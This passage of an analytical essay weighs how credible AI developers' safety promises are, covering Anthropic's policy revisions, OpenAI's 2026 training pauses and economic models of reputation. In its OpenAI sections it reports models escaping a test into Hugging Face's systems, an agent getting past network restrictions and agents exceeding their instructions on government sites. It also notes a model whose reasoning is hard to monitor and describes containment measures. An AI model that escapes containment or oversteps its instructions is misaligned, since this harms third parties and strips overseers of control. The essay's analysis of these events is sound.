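This advantage shrinks as the trigger gets closer, because an opportunist would rather rewrite a rule just before it applies than break it just afterwards. Suppose a developer that revises its rule is equally likely to be honest and fixing a flaw or opportunistic and avoiding the rule. An honest developer is equally likely to discover the flaw in any of the four years before the trigger. An opportunist keeps the promise for as long as it attracts staff and goodwill, so in this example it waits until the last year 80 per cent of the time.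 If the revision comes in one of the first three years, the probability that the developer is honest rises from 0.5 to 0.79. If it comes in the fourth, the probability falls to 0.24. Outsiders will find this inference hard to make because, unlike the developer, they usually don't know roughly how close the trigger is.

Anthropic had already made two smaller changes shortly before it first activated its third safety level in May 2025. In 2023 it had promised to define the tests for its fourth level before training models that needed the third. It dropped this promise on 31 March 2025, saying that dangerous abilities do not come in neat levels. On 14 May it narrowed the security standard for the third level to exclude employees with advanced access to model weights. It explained that people were more likely to misuse a model by getting round its safeguards than by stealing it. Its reasons were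 plausible and it published both changes, but the timing would also fit a company weakening its commitments to avoid having to meet them.

Version 3 also came fairly soon before Anthropic said it had met a major threshold. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, the company said that its newest model could not yet do all the work of a junior researcher, but that it was getting harder to be confident of this. On 10 November, it said in an amended filing for its planned share sale that it had met its current policy's threshold for AI greatly speeding up AI research, as Zinner reported in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026). It based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, not on its existing models.

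Under version 2.2, a model that could dramatically accelerate AI progress would have required at least enough security to stop states from stealing its weights. Under version 3.4, reaching the threshold obliges Anthropic to pursue ambitious security research, monitor its internal AI development closely, test its models' alignment and report on all of this. Security strong enough to stop states remains a recommendation for the industry. The comparison is inexact because version 2.2 applied to individual models, and Anthropic does not consider its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to have met even the current threshold. Still, the company relaxed its most demanding obligation eight and a half months before it announced that a revised version of the condition had been met.

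That timing is somewhat worse for Anthropic's credibility than a revision in 2024 would have been, and much better than one in December 2026. On 10 February the company also said that a threshold was getting close, which counts in its favour because an opportunist hoping to pass off the change as routine would probably have kept quiet.

### The pressure to declare a threshold uncrossed

A simple formula expresses Karnofsky's argument about pressure. Suppose that declaring a threshold crossed costs a developer C, through delays and extra safeguards. If the developer has crossed the threshold and carries on without declaring it, it can expect to lose D, from accidents or lawsuits. Declaring benefits the developer only if the probability that it has crossed the threshold exceeds C/D. With D at $500 million and C at $50 million, it should declare the threshold crossed as soon as it thinks the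 chance is above 10 per cent. If a long pause raises C to $400 million, it will wait until it is 80 per cent sure, which it may never be because the tests are ambiguous.

A harsher consequence therefore makes the promise look stronger but the developer less willing to admit that the consequence applies. Outsiders cannot take the developer's judgement at face value, just as they cannot with the private forecasts of Canzoneri's central bank. Staff can bias that judgement without lying, simply by giving themselves the benefit of the doubt on each close call.

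Anthropic's record fits the argument reasonably well. In May 2025 it activated its third level of safeguards while still unsure whether its models required them, and it later described the cost as reasonable. In November 2026 it announced that it had crossed the research threshold, at a time when crossing it required a delay only if Anthropic was clearly ahead or its capable rivals were all careful. In both cases the company leaned towards caution and could expect the consequences to be bearable.

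The months before the November announcement were less reassuring. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, described how the definition of this threshold had changed since the previous report. In April the company had clarified that the threshold concerned the overall pace of AI progress, not the productivity of its researchers. On 8 July it decided that AI's contribution would not count if it only kept the overall pace steady by offsetting a slowdown elsewhere. It reasoned that the threshold should mark the start of runaway self-improvement, which a steady pace would not indicate. The reason is sensible, but the change made the threshold harder to reach, and the company made it one week before the date that the August report covers.

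The public version of the report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two, and one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The company thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that an overall factor above two was plausible. The public statement was accurate, but a reader would not have guessed from it that the estimate was so close to two.

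METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models in mid-July were low, but found it "plausible" that the models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they hadn't. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, read its public findings and judged in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that the models had already crossed it. Anthropic's complaint about ambiguous thresholds has some merit when informed people disagree like this, but ambiguity also gives a company more room to choose the answer that suits it.

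The November declaration also does not prove that the lighter consequences made Anthropic candid. METR had published its findings five days earlier, and a company that misleads investors in a share-sale filing can face legal claims. Successive versions of the filing became franker. On 26 October Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards, and on 2 November it added that this had already happened. Zinner found no separate announcement of the new determination in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

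Anthropic had been more forthcoming about some smaller lapses. In October 2024 it listed four ways it had fallen short of the letter of version 1.0, including finishing a round of tests three days late. It judged that none had posed more than a minimal risk. It also rewrote the relevant requirements, for example by extending the testing interval from three months to six so that staff would not have to rush. Observers could reasonably credit the company for the disclosure, but part of its remedy was to relax the rule, which improves a compliance record without any change in conduct.

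### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

OpenAI added its own clause about competitors to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The clause allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, to announce the adjustment publicly, to check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and to keep its own safeguards at a more protective level.

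In one respect, this clause is easier to check than the one in Anthropic's version 2.2. OpenAI's clause depends on a rival releasing a system, which everyone can see, whereas Anthropic could have acted when it thought a rival was about to cross a threshold. But OpenAI still decides for itself whether the rival's system is high-risk and whether its safeguards are comparable.

Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, in May 2024, said the company would pause development or deployment, or take other steps, if a model approached a dangerous capability before the safeguards were ready. The February 2025 revision presented the safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and warned that the company's own adoption of them might depend on whether other developers adopted them. This condition is vaguer than OpenAI's clause because it does not specify how many others must adopt the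 safeguards or what Google DeepMind would do instead.

Meta's February 2025 framework committed the company to stop developing a model that posed a critical risk it could not reduce. But a model counted as critical only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a rival's release of an equally capable model could lower the risk rating of Meta's model. By July 2026, the Future of Life Institute listed Meta and the other three among the developers that had weakened or dropped a pledge to pause unilaterally.

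Clauses like these make each developer's promise depend on its least careful rival. Suppose a developer has three competitors, and each has a 10 per cent chance in a given year of releasing a dangerous model without safeguards. The chance that at least one does so is 27 per cent, so the promise would lapse in about one year out of four even if the developer never looked for an excuse. With six competitors, the chance is 47 per cent.

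Conditional promises can also help when two developers would each prefer to wait if the other did, because a promise to match a careful rival gives both a reason to wait. Anthropic's commitment to be at least as careful as its competitors, if they are all careful, has this form. Such promises work only if developers can see one another's precautions. Anthropic requires "strong evidence" of those precautions, which few companies now provide.

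The order of events is consistent with copying. Anthropic probably added its competitor clause in October 2024, Google DeepMind followed in February 2025 and OpenAI in April. But the three clauses differ in wording and requirements, and none of the companies cited another's clause as its reason. All three faced the same pressures, including stronger competition and less government interest in regulation. Semafor reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single company could slow down without government rules. Companies that share this view would make similar changes even without copying one another.

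Rivals may have influenced Anthropic as well as the other way round. Version 3.0 separates a company's own plans from its recommendations for the industry, an approach similar to the one Google DeepMind had taken a year earlier. At least two rivals had also loosened their pause promises before Anthropic's 2026 revision, which makes it harder to blame that revision for the general weakening of such promises, as one of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers did. Williams and Freund, however, are worried about what happens next. Better evidence that others were copying Anthropic would be a developer citing version 3 when it weakened its own promise, or making a similar change within weeks although nothing else in its situation had changed.

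## What does a developer prove by keeping a costly commitment?

A developer that keeps a costly commitment proves that it would make that sacrifice in those circumstances, but proves much less about what it would do if the sacrifice were ten times larger. For example, from August to November 2026, OpenAI twice halted some of its training, delayed a powerful model and shelved the next one, even though it and three other leading developers had already loosened the wording of their pause promises. The restraint was real, but most of it lasted only a few weeks and came soon after OpenAI's own systems had failed.

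### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a different, unreleased model. Critical is the highest level in OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. It means, roughly, that a model could break into many well-protected systems without human guidance. OpenAI had rated its earlier models no higher than "High". It paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls.

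On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week halt to reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on the latest models the company intended to release. The halt was apparently over by then, but OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August. On 1 September, its *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra was Critical and judged its safeguards good enough for release. Astra was on the market by 4 September, four weeks after the first warning.

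The second pause began with an incident on 20 September, when an AI agent in training got past OpenAI's network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that the company first stopped the affected run and "subsequently decided" to pause all other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models. OpenAI announced the pause on 25 September, hours after disclosing that it was reviewing cases of its agents exceeding their instructions on government websites (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). OpenAI dates the pause from 20 September to 1 October, but the wider halt may have been shorter.

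On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, the next version of the model. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. Seven weeks later, on 17 November, OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report on a later version.

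The next day OpenAI described a stricter process with three stages: research, use by staff, and release (日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*, 2026, in Japanese). A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without an internet connection, and a central system can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

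### Did the framework require these steps?

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* does not allow the company to deploy a model that reaches its High threshold until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must also have adequate safeguards during development, even if it does not plan to release the model. Fortune (2026) reports that the framework had committed OpenAI to pausing development at the Critical threshold to allow time to work out further safeguards. A group of senior staff recommends which safeguards are adequate, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision.

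| Step | What the framework required | What OpenAI did | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning on 7 August | Nothing extra until Astra reached Critical | Paused some work because Astra might be Critical | More |
| Two-week training halt | Adequate safeguards while developing a Critical model | Halted some training of Astra and other models | Broader, but perhaps less than required for Astra |
| Release of Astra | Risks sufficiently minimised | Released it after judging that they were | As required, on OpenAI's own judgement |
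| September pause | Adequate safeguards while developing a Critical model | Stopped work after a safeguard failed | As required, perhaps more |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | Risks sufficiently minimised | Held it back over unauthorised behaviour | Probably more |
| November process | No such staged process, as far as its general rules show | Added reviews and tighter containment | More |

The two-week halt is the hardest to classify. OpenAI gave no exact dates for it, and Condon places the company's first halt in July. If that is right, the halt began before OpenAI suspected that Astra was Critical, so the framework's rule for Critical models cannot have been the original reason. The rule mattered more from 7 August, yet OpenAI continued some training and evaluation of Astra that met its new security requirements. This was consistent with the rule if it allows development under adequate safeguards,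 but not if it requires development to stop until the company has worked out what those safeguards are, which is closer to Fortune's description. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*, thought that the steps followed the framework.

OpenAI may have missed one of its newer standards in September. In August it had said it expected staff to pause the activity if they could not rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes of a highest-priority alert. On 20 September its monitoring caught the agent within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the company stopped the run only after about two and a half hours, according to 日本時事新聞. It is unclear whether the alert was highest-priority. The 35-second system would not have solved this problem on its own, because it shortens the time needed to carry out an order but doesn't help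 people decide on one faster.

OpenAI was also changing the framework while applying it. In its August statement, the company promised to "evolve" it, which eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) described as rewriting an outdated rulebook. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to document their safety arguments before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run, and said a framework to codify this was still in preparation.

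The timing counts against OpenAI, because the old rule had already started to apply. But the company had accepted some of that rule's consequences, and the changes it described mostly added requirements. It also did not invoke its 2025 clause about competitors in its August and September statements. The rewritten framework will be a better test. If it no longer obliges OpenAI to hold back a Critical model during development, the company will have kept the promise once and then withdrawn it.

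### How much the restraint cost

OpenAI has published one figure, an estimate that monitoring takes roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the model activity it monitors. The percentage is relative to the monitored activity, not to all the company's computing power. If that activity accounted for a quarter of the total, monitoring would add only about 5 per cent. The company also wrote that its security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no amount. More recently, it described pausing the training and evaluation of its most capable models as a competitive sacrifice, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

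The cost of delaying Astra depends on when OpenAI would otherwise have released it. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) noted that the timing of the release had been unclear, so outsiders have no planned date from which to measure the delay. At most four weeks passed between the warning and the release, and OpenAI would have needed part of that time for ordinary testing. It could also keep selling its existing models.

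Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* on 11 September that OpenAI had stopped accepting new customers for its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because Astra was using so much computing capacity. A shortage like this makes monitoring more expensive, since the company could have used the same chips to serve paying customers. But it may make a pause in training cheaper if the company can use the idle chips commercially. There is no evidence that OpenAI did this in September, but anyone estimating the cost of the pause would need to know whether it did.

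Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra was probably a larger sacrifice than either training halt, because OpenAI gave up a nearly finished product. It did so the day before its chief executive, Sam Altman, was due to speak at the company's annual conference for software developers, a natural place to launch a model. Still, OpenAI was already selling GPT-6 Astra, and it had a newer version only seven weeks later.

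### Other reasons to hold back

A sincere commitment to safety would explain all of these decisions. That explanation fits best where OpenAI did more than its framework required, as when it extended its new monitoring to models at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had rated only High. There is also evidence of restraint that the company did not advertise. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that scrutinises OpenAI's restructuring, cites court testimony by Zico Kolter, who chairs the board's safety committee. He said the committee had twice formally requested the delay of a model. The campaign calls this only limited evidence that the committee is doing its job, but it's hard to see how a company would gain publicity from delays that came to light in a trial.

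OpenAI may also have been repairing its security after an embarrassing failure. It told reporters in August that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", as Fortune reported, but its September account described a two-week pause after the Hugging Face incident to harden its training systems. Both training pauses followed a breakdown in containment. Even a company that cared only about profit might well have ordered them, because it would want to keep its models from damaging its own systems and attacking other businesses. Constantin made a related point in August, that the caution came after the failures.

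Legal and political risk gave the company another motive. OpenAI faced lawsuits and investigations, and Condon describes pressure from lawmakers to slow down. OpenAI told the White House about the delay to Astra in advance, and it announced that it was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. But Trump had just said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", so OpenAI was not doing what he wanted. It may have had more to gain from legislators and from its campaign for shared safety standards, since a company can more easily persuade rivals to accept common limits if it has recently slowed down itself.

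The most cynical explanation is publicity. A warning that a model may be able to break into well-protected systems also advertises how capable the model is. *Path to Astra*, which appeared days before the launch, described the model's safeguards but also reported that it had scored 100 per cent on a test of cyber skills. Publicity fits the August and September statements about Astra fairly well but fits the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra badly, because OpenAI had to admit that its newer model did not behave well enough, and the *Wall Street Journal* reported the news before the company announced it.

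A developer may want to be careful, need to fix its systems and enjoy the attention, all at the same time. Its credibility depends on whether it would have acted the same way without the other benefits, which may be absent next time. The following evidence would help to separate these explanations.

| Main motive | Pattern to expect | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment | Restraint continues without a recent incident, even when a rival is ahead | Internal schedules that show large losses; delays that OpenAI never publicised |
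| Security repair | Pauses follow failures and end once engineers fix the fault | Records showing that engineers wanted the same halt for ordinary business reasons |
| Legal and political protection | Restraint rises and falls with hearings, lawsuits and proposed laws | Legal advice behind each pause; safeguards that weaken when pressure eases |
| Publicity | Dramatic warnings come just before launches | Marketing plans; little change in training or release dates |

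On the public evidence, security repairs are enough to explain the two training halts, though not necessarily their full length. Commitment explains the shelved release and the earlier private delays better than publicity does. Legal risk is harder to rule out, particularly for GPT-6.1 Astra. A model that exceeds its instructions is a liability to its maker, and OpenAI had disclosed several such incidents three days earlier.

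Critics also point to a sacrifice that OpenAI did not make. Marcus (2026), in *Pause OpenAI, now*, objects that Astra was harder to monitor by reading its written reasoning. He cites the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who found that the model could apparently solve hard mathematics problems without writing down any steps. Mowshowitz (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, was also alarmed, although he thought that leaks had briefly made things look even worse than they were. OpenAI was therefore spending heavily on monitoring while selling a model that was harder to monitor. It had other ways to watch Astra, including detectors that inspect the model's internal activity, so the release does not prove that OpenAI was indifferent to safety. But a company that put safety first might have waited until it had a model whose reasoning people could follow.

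### OpenAI's earlier promises

OpenAI had already made a costly promise in July 2023, when it pledged 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team that had four years to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune, citing unnamed sources, reported that month that the team had never received anything close to the promised share and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests.

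The promise set no yearly amount, and OpenAI could have argued that it had until 2027 to deliver. But dissolving the team after less than a year made it hard to claim that the original plan was on course. Outsiders could not see how the company divided its chips, so it could neglect the promise for months without losing any trust. They can't check the 20 per cent figure for monitoring either, although that figure is an estimate of current spending, not a pledge.

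Reports from 2024 also suggest that OpenAI put a launch date ahead of testing. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* recounts a *Washington Post* story that the company rushed through its internal tests of GPT-4o in a single week. A whistleblower told the newspaper that staff had planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe, and added, "We basically failed at the process." The account comes from insiders with a grievance. If it is accurate, OpenAI behaved very differently from a company that shelves a model on the eve of its own conference.

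The improvement may show that OpenAI's leaders have become more careful, or that carelessness could now hurt the company more. GPT-4o could not have broken into another company's systems on its own, so OpenAI had less to lose by rushing it. If the second explanation is right, OpenAI will be careful about risks that would hurt it quickly, such as a cyberattack traced to its models, but it may be less careful about harms that take years to appear or fall mostly on other people.

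### Cheap promises and dear ones

Suppose that each developer has a limit W, the longest delay it would accept to keep a promise. An observer who sees it accept a delay of c weeks learns only that W is at least c. The probability that it would also accept a longer delay of d weeks is then

P(W ≥ d) / P(W ≥ c),

where both probabilities are what the observer believed beforehand. If the observer thought that any limit between 0 and 52 weeks was equally likely, there was a 50 per cent chance that the developer would accept a delay of 26 weeks. Seeing it wait 4 weeks raises this only to 54 per cent. Seeing it wait 20 weeks raises it to 81 per cent.

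A more sceptical observer learns more from the short delay. If she had thought that half of all developers would refuse to wait even 4 weeks and that only a tenth would wait 26, a 4-week delay would raise her estimate that this developer would wait 26 weeks from 10 to 20 per cent, and she would still expect it to break the longer promise.

Only the part of a delay that the developer would have preferred to avoid counts as evidence of its commitment. If a developer pauses for four weeks but needed two of them to repair its systems anyway, it has shown only that it would give up the other two. Several short pauses are also weaker evidence than one long pause, because each may end before the developer loses a customer or falls behind a rival. They become more informative if the losses accumulate, so it would help to know how much OpenAI lost from all its pauses combined.

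Anthropic's experience shows that observers can learn little from a promise that is less expensive to keep. In May 2025, Anthropic activated its third level of safeguards, which included stronger protection for its model weights and filters to block help with chemical and biological weapons. It released Claude Opus 4, the model they covered, on the same day, so the safeguards caused no visible delay, and Anthropic called their cost reasonable. An observer could fairly have concluded that Anthropic would spend money on engineering and computing power and accept some inconvenience to its users.

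Keeping that commitment did not show that the company would also pause while a careless rival overtook it, and nine months later it withdrew its promise to do so, which would have required a much greater sacrifice. The six-week delay it announced in November 2026 is better evidence that it is willing to wait, but as with OpenAI's pauses, the strength of that evidence depends on how much the company lost and whether it needed the time for security work anyway.

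OpenAI's leaders have now made more demanding promises. Altman wrote in August that the whole field would need shared standards but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime" (ABC News, *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack*, 2026). By Mowshowitz's summary, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has committed to holding off on further scaling, alone if necessary, but warns that OpenAI can't solve the problem alone. The pauses of 2026 make it more believable that OpenAI will stop for a few weeks after its safeguards fail. They provide little evidence about whether it would stop for six months because of an ambiguous test result, if it had no recent incident to explain to the public and a competitor was about to release a better model.

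## Who punishes a broken safety promise, and how hard?

Customers and investors can punish a company severely when its misconduct harms them, but they hardly react when it harms strangers. AI safety promises are mostly about harm to strangers, such as the victims of a biological attack, so a developer that breaks such a promise may lose very little business. Distrust can still hurt developers in other ways. In September 2026, it helped block a slowdown that four of them had endorsed.

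### What a cheating seller has to lose

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked when a seller will keep a promise about quality that no court enforces. The sellers in their model care only about money. Customers can't check quality before they buy, but they talk to one another freely, so a seller that cheats one customer loses them all by the next period.

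Even the threat of losing customers can fail to deter cheating. If competition has pushed the price down to the cost of making a good product, an honest seller makes no profit on future sales. It loses nothing when its customers leave, so it cheats. Customers foresee this and pay only what the lowest quality is worth, so nobody sells anything better.

To stay honest, the seller needs a profit that it would be sorry to lose. In a simplified version of the model, it sells one unit per period at a price p. A good unit costs H to make, a bad one costs L, and the interest rate is r. An honest seller earns p − H every period, which is worth (p − H)/r today. A cheat earns p − L once, which is worth (p − L)/(1 + r). Honesty pays if the first is larger, and this condition reduces to

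p − H > r(H − L).

The profit per period from honest dealing must therefore exceed the saving from cheating multiplied by the interest rate. In Klein and Leffler's model, a cheating seller can also sell more units while the deception lasts, which raises the profit needed to keep the seller honest.

Suppose thorough safety testing adds $100 million to the cost of each release. If a developer values a dollar of profit from its next release at q = 0.9 of a dollar now, its implied interest rate is 11 per cent per release, and it will test properly if cheating would lose it at least $11 million in profit on each later release. With q = 0.5, the interest rate is 100 per cent and the figure rises to $100 million. Only profit that depends on trust counts, so even a very profitable developer could have no reason to test if its customers would stay anyway.

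High profits attract new competitors, but Klein and Leffler argue that sellers then compete by spending the extra profit on things that lose their value if customers leave, such as advertising, rather than by cutting prices. Customers can take such conspicuous spending as a sign that the seller plans to stay honest. An AI developer's reputation for safety would be an asset of this kind. Its data centres would be a much weaker guarantee, because another company could quickly rent them if its customers left.

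The mechanism also works only if customers know which seller cheated them. If they don't, Klein and Leffler point out, every firm in the industry loses trust, and each has less reason to keep its promises. If one of four similar AI developers broke a safety promise and the lost trust cost the industry $400 million, that developer might bear only $100 million of the loss.

The main difficulty for AI safety, though, is that Klein and Leffler's customers leave because they expect a bad product. A bank that uses an AI model to write software gets the same software whether or not the developer checked that the model cannot help someone make a virus. The bank's staff would suffer in a pandemic like everyone else, but switching suppliers would barely reduce that risk, and the bank would bear the whole cost.

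Whether a developer profits from breaking a safety promise can depend on who is harmed. In a hypothetical example, a developer with q = 0.9 can save $100 million by skipping tests. If the resulting faults harm its customers and it loses $200 million of profit in every later period, the loss is worth $1.8 billion today. If only strangers are at risk and the developer loses a few principled customers worth $8 million a period, the loss is worth $72 million today, leaving the developer $28 million ahead.

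### Fraud and pollution

Economists have measured the reputational penalty for misconduct by looking at how share prices move when the news breaks. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, studied all 585 companies that US authorities pursued for false accounts between 1978 and 2002. The companies lost 38 per cent of their market value on average. About a quarter of that loss came from correcting share prices that had rested on false figures, and 9 per cent of it came from expected fines and lawsuits. The remaining two-thirds was lost reputation, meaning that investors, customers and suppliers would offer the company worse terms from then on.

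Damage to their reputations cost these companies more than 7.5 times as much as all their legal penalties, which averaged $23.5 million. For every dollar by which a company had inflated its value, it lost that dollar, plus 36 cents in legal penalties and $2.71 from damage to its reputation. The losses were larger at companies that relied more on implicit contracts, which are understandings that courts can't easily enforce.

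The reputational figure is what remains after subtracting the other two parts, so it could include costs that have little to do with trust, such as the disruption of a long investigation. The sample also contains only companies that were caught. Karpoff and colleagues very roughly estimate, from how many companies later correct their accounts, that the authorities catch at least 40 per cent of offenders. Breaches of AI safety promises may well come to light less often.

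The results for pollution are very different. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that companies which broke environmental laws lost market value, but only about as much as their legal penalties would explain. According to a summary of the same title by the asset manager Mirova, the study covered 478 violations between 1980 and 2000, and the first report of an allegation cut the company's share price by 1.69 per cent on average. Where the penalties were known, fines and damages averaged $13.2 million and clean-up costs $93.6 million. Any reputational loss was too small to distinguish from zero.

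Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, repeated the analysis and got the same result. In more recent cases, they found that share prices fell less and the reputational part of the fall was still insignificant. People have become more concerned about the environment since the 1980s, but on this evidence their concern has not led to a significant reputational penalty for polluters in the stock market.

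Comparing fraud with pollution can't isolate the effect of who gets hurt, because a company that falsifies its accounts also gives investors reason to doubt everything else it tells them, whereas a chemical spill may be an accident. The British study *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2017) partly avoids this problem by comparing different kinds of misconduct by financial firms under the same regulators. It found reputational losses nearly nine times the size of the fines when a firm had harmed its customers or investors, and none when it had harmed third parties. In the paper's 2011 version, news of a fine for harming third parties had, if anything, a slightly positive effect on the share price.

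An AI developer should therefore expect very different reactions to different failures. If its agents delete or leak a customer's data, the case resembles fraud. If its model helps a stranger build a weapon, or breaks into another company's systems, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face, the case is closer to pollution. A false safety claim in a share-sale document also resembles fraud, because investors rely on it, so a developer that lists its shares may become more careful about what it claims. But investors would be punishing the developer for misleading them, not for endangering anyone else.

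Polluters paid for their clean-ups, but a developer that breaks a voluntary promise to protect third parties may face neither a large market penalty nor a fine, unless a law covers the same conduct.

### Excuses and substitutes

Governments that borrow abroad offer a longer record of broken promises. In *Reputation and International Cooperation*, Tomz (2007) used archives in nine countries to study three centuries of lending. He found strong evidence that governments repay to protect their reputations. Lenders revised their opinion of a borrower when it acted unexpectedly. They seldom threatened military action or trade sanctions, and they seldom agreed among themselves to refuse a defaulter new loans.

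If lenders respond to surprises, they must judge each payment in light of the circumstances. They learn little when a government stops paying in a depression, as everyone expected, but a good deal when it stops paying in a boom. *Sovereign Debt as a Contingent Claim* (1988) built a model on a similar distinction, between a default that lenders excuse because of bad conditions and an unjustified repudiation. In the model's reputational equilibrium, governments sometimes default excusably but never repudiate. However, if a government cares too little about the future, lenders limit how much they lend it.

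Observers could judge a developer the same way when it drops a safeguard but, as with escape clauses, only if they can check the circumstances. Lenders can see a war or a failed harvest, but a developer often doesn't disclose its reasons.

Bulow and Rogoff (1989), in *Sovereign Debt*, doubted that a reputation for repayment could support lending at all, because a defaulter can save instead of borrowing. Suppose a country borrows $100 million in every bad year and repays $105 million in the good year that follows. One good year it refuses to repay and deposits $95.2 million in a foreign bank at the same 5 per cent interest. In the next bad year it withdraws $100 million, exactly what it would have borrowed. It can repeat this for ever, and it is $9.8 million better off in every good year. Lenders can foresee this, so they never make the first loan.

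The full proof in Bulow and Rogoff's 1988 working paper also covers unpredictable bad years, which the country can insure against in advance. It assumes that foreign banks will honour the country's deposits and that the old lenders cannot seize them. If the lenders can impose a direct penalty, such as blocking the country's trade, they can lend up to the value of that penalty, but a good repayment record does not raise this limit. Where lenders compete, the fear of losing one of them can support debt only up to the cost of switching to another.

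The same reasoning applies to an AI developer that can replace the people who stop trusting it. If fifty researchers resign over a broken promise and their replacements each cost $300,000 a year more, the punishment is $15 million a year, regardless of how angry the researchers are. It is greater only if the people who left could do work that nobody else can.

Bulow and Rogoff also raise a coordination problem. As in Barro and Gordon's model, a longer punishment makes a bigger promise credible, but each lender needs to know how long the others will keep punishing. A customer who boycotts a developer faces the same problem, because giving up the product achieves little if the other customers return after a month.

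Kehoe and Cole (1997) replied in *Reviving Reputation Models of International Debt* that a country relies on trust in many other relationships. A default might damage those as well, and money in a foreign bank cannot replace them. Later evidence also counts against Bulow and Rogoff's scepticism about reputation. Eberhardt (2021), in *(At Least) Four Theories for Sovereign Default*, tested four explanations of default on data from developing and emerging economies from 1970 to 2015, and found that reputation and spillovers between countries mattered more than punishment or domestic politics.

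Kehoe and Cole's point suggests why customers might punish a company for harming strangers. A company that lied about its weapons tests may also be lying about how it handles their data. But if people commonly reasoned this way, polluters and the British firms that harmed third parties should have lost much more than they did. Perhaps customers saw those cases as carelessness and would react more strongly to a deliberate lie.

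In a survey published in 2000, Alan Blinder asked central bankers what makes people believe them. *Credibility and Transparency of Central Banks* (2004) reports that private-sector economists gave much the same answers to similar questions. The economists thought the best ways to earn credibility were a history of honesty and a high degree of independence. These are opinions rather than measurements of what works, but the central bankers agree with the people who judge whether to believe them.

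Independence is the harder of the two for a developer to obtain. Governments made central banks independent to protect them from politicians who would gain from a burst of inflation, but a developer's directors answer to investors who would gain from an early release.

### What each audience can do

The people who rely on a developer's promises have different ways to punish it.

| Audience | What it can withhold | Whether a breach harms it |
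|---|---|---|
| Customers | Revenue | Yes, if the model fails them or exposes their data; otherwise no more than anyone else |
| Staff | Their work, and their silence about what they have seen | As members of the public, though those with shares gain from early releases |
| Investors | Capital | Through lawsuits, bans or scandals, though they also share the gains |
| Governments | Contracts, and freedom from regulation | Through harm to their citizens |
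| Evaluators and critics | Approval | No more than anyone else |
| Rivals | Their own restraint | They may lose customers to a developer that cut corners, or suffer in a general loss of trust |
| The public | Political tolerance | Yes, but few people can tell that a breach has occurred |

Customers can punish a company most directly, but they have shown little sign of doing so. Some may have left OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, but within two months demand was so high that the company was turning away new subscribers to its Pro plan. In ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Nick Reese, a former official at the US Department of Homeland Security, observed that people tolerate serious failures of AI but not airline crashes. One likely reason is that an airline's own customers are among those harmed in a crash.

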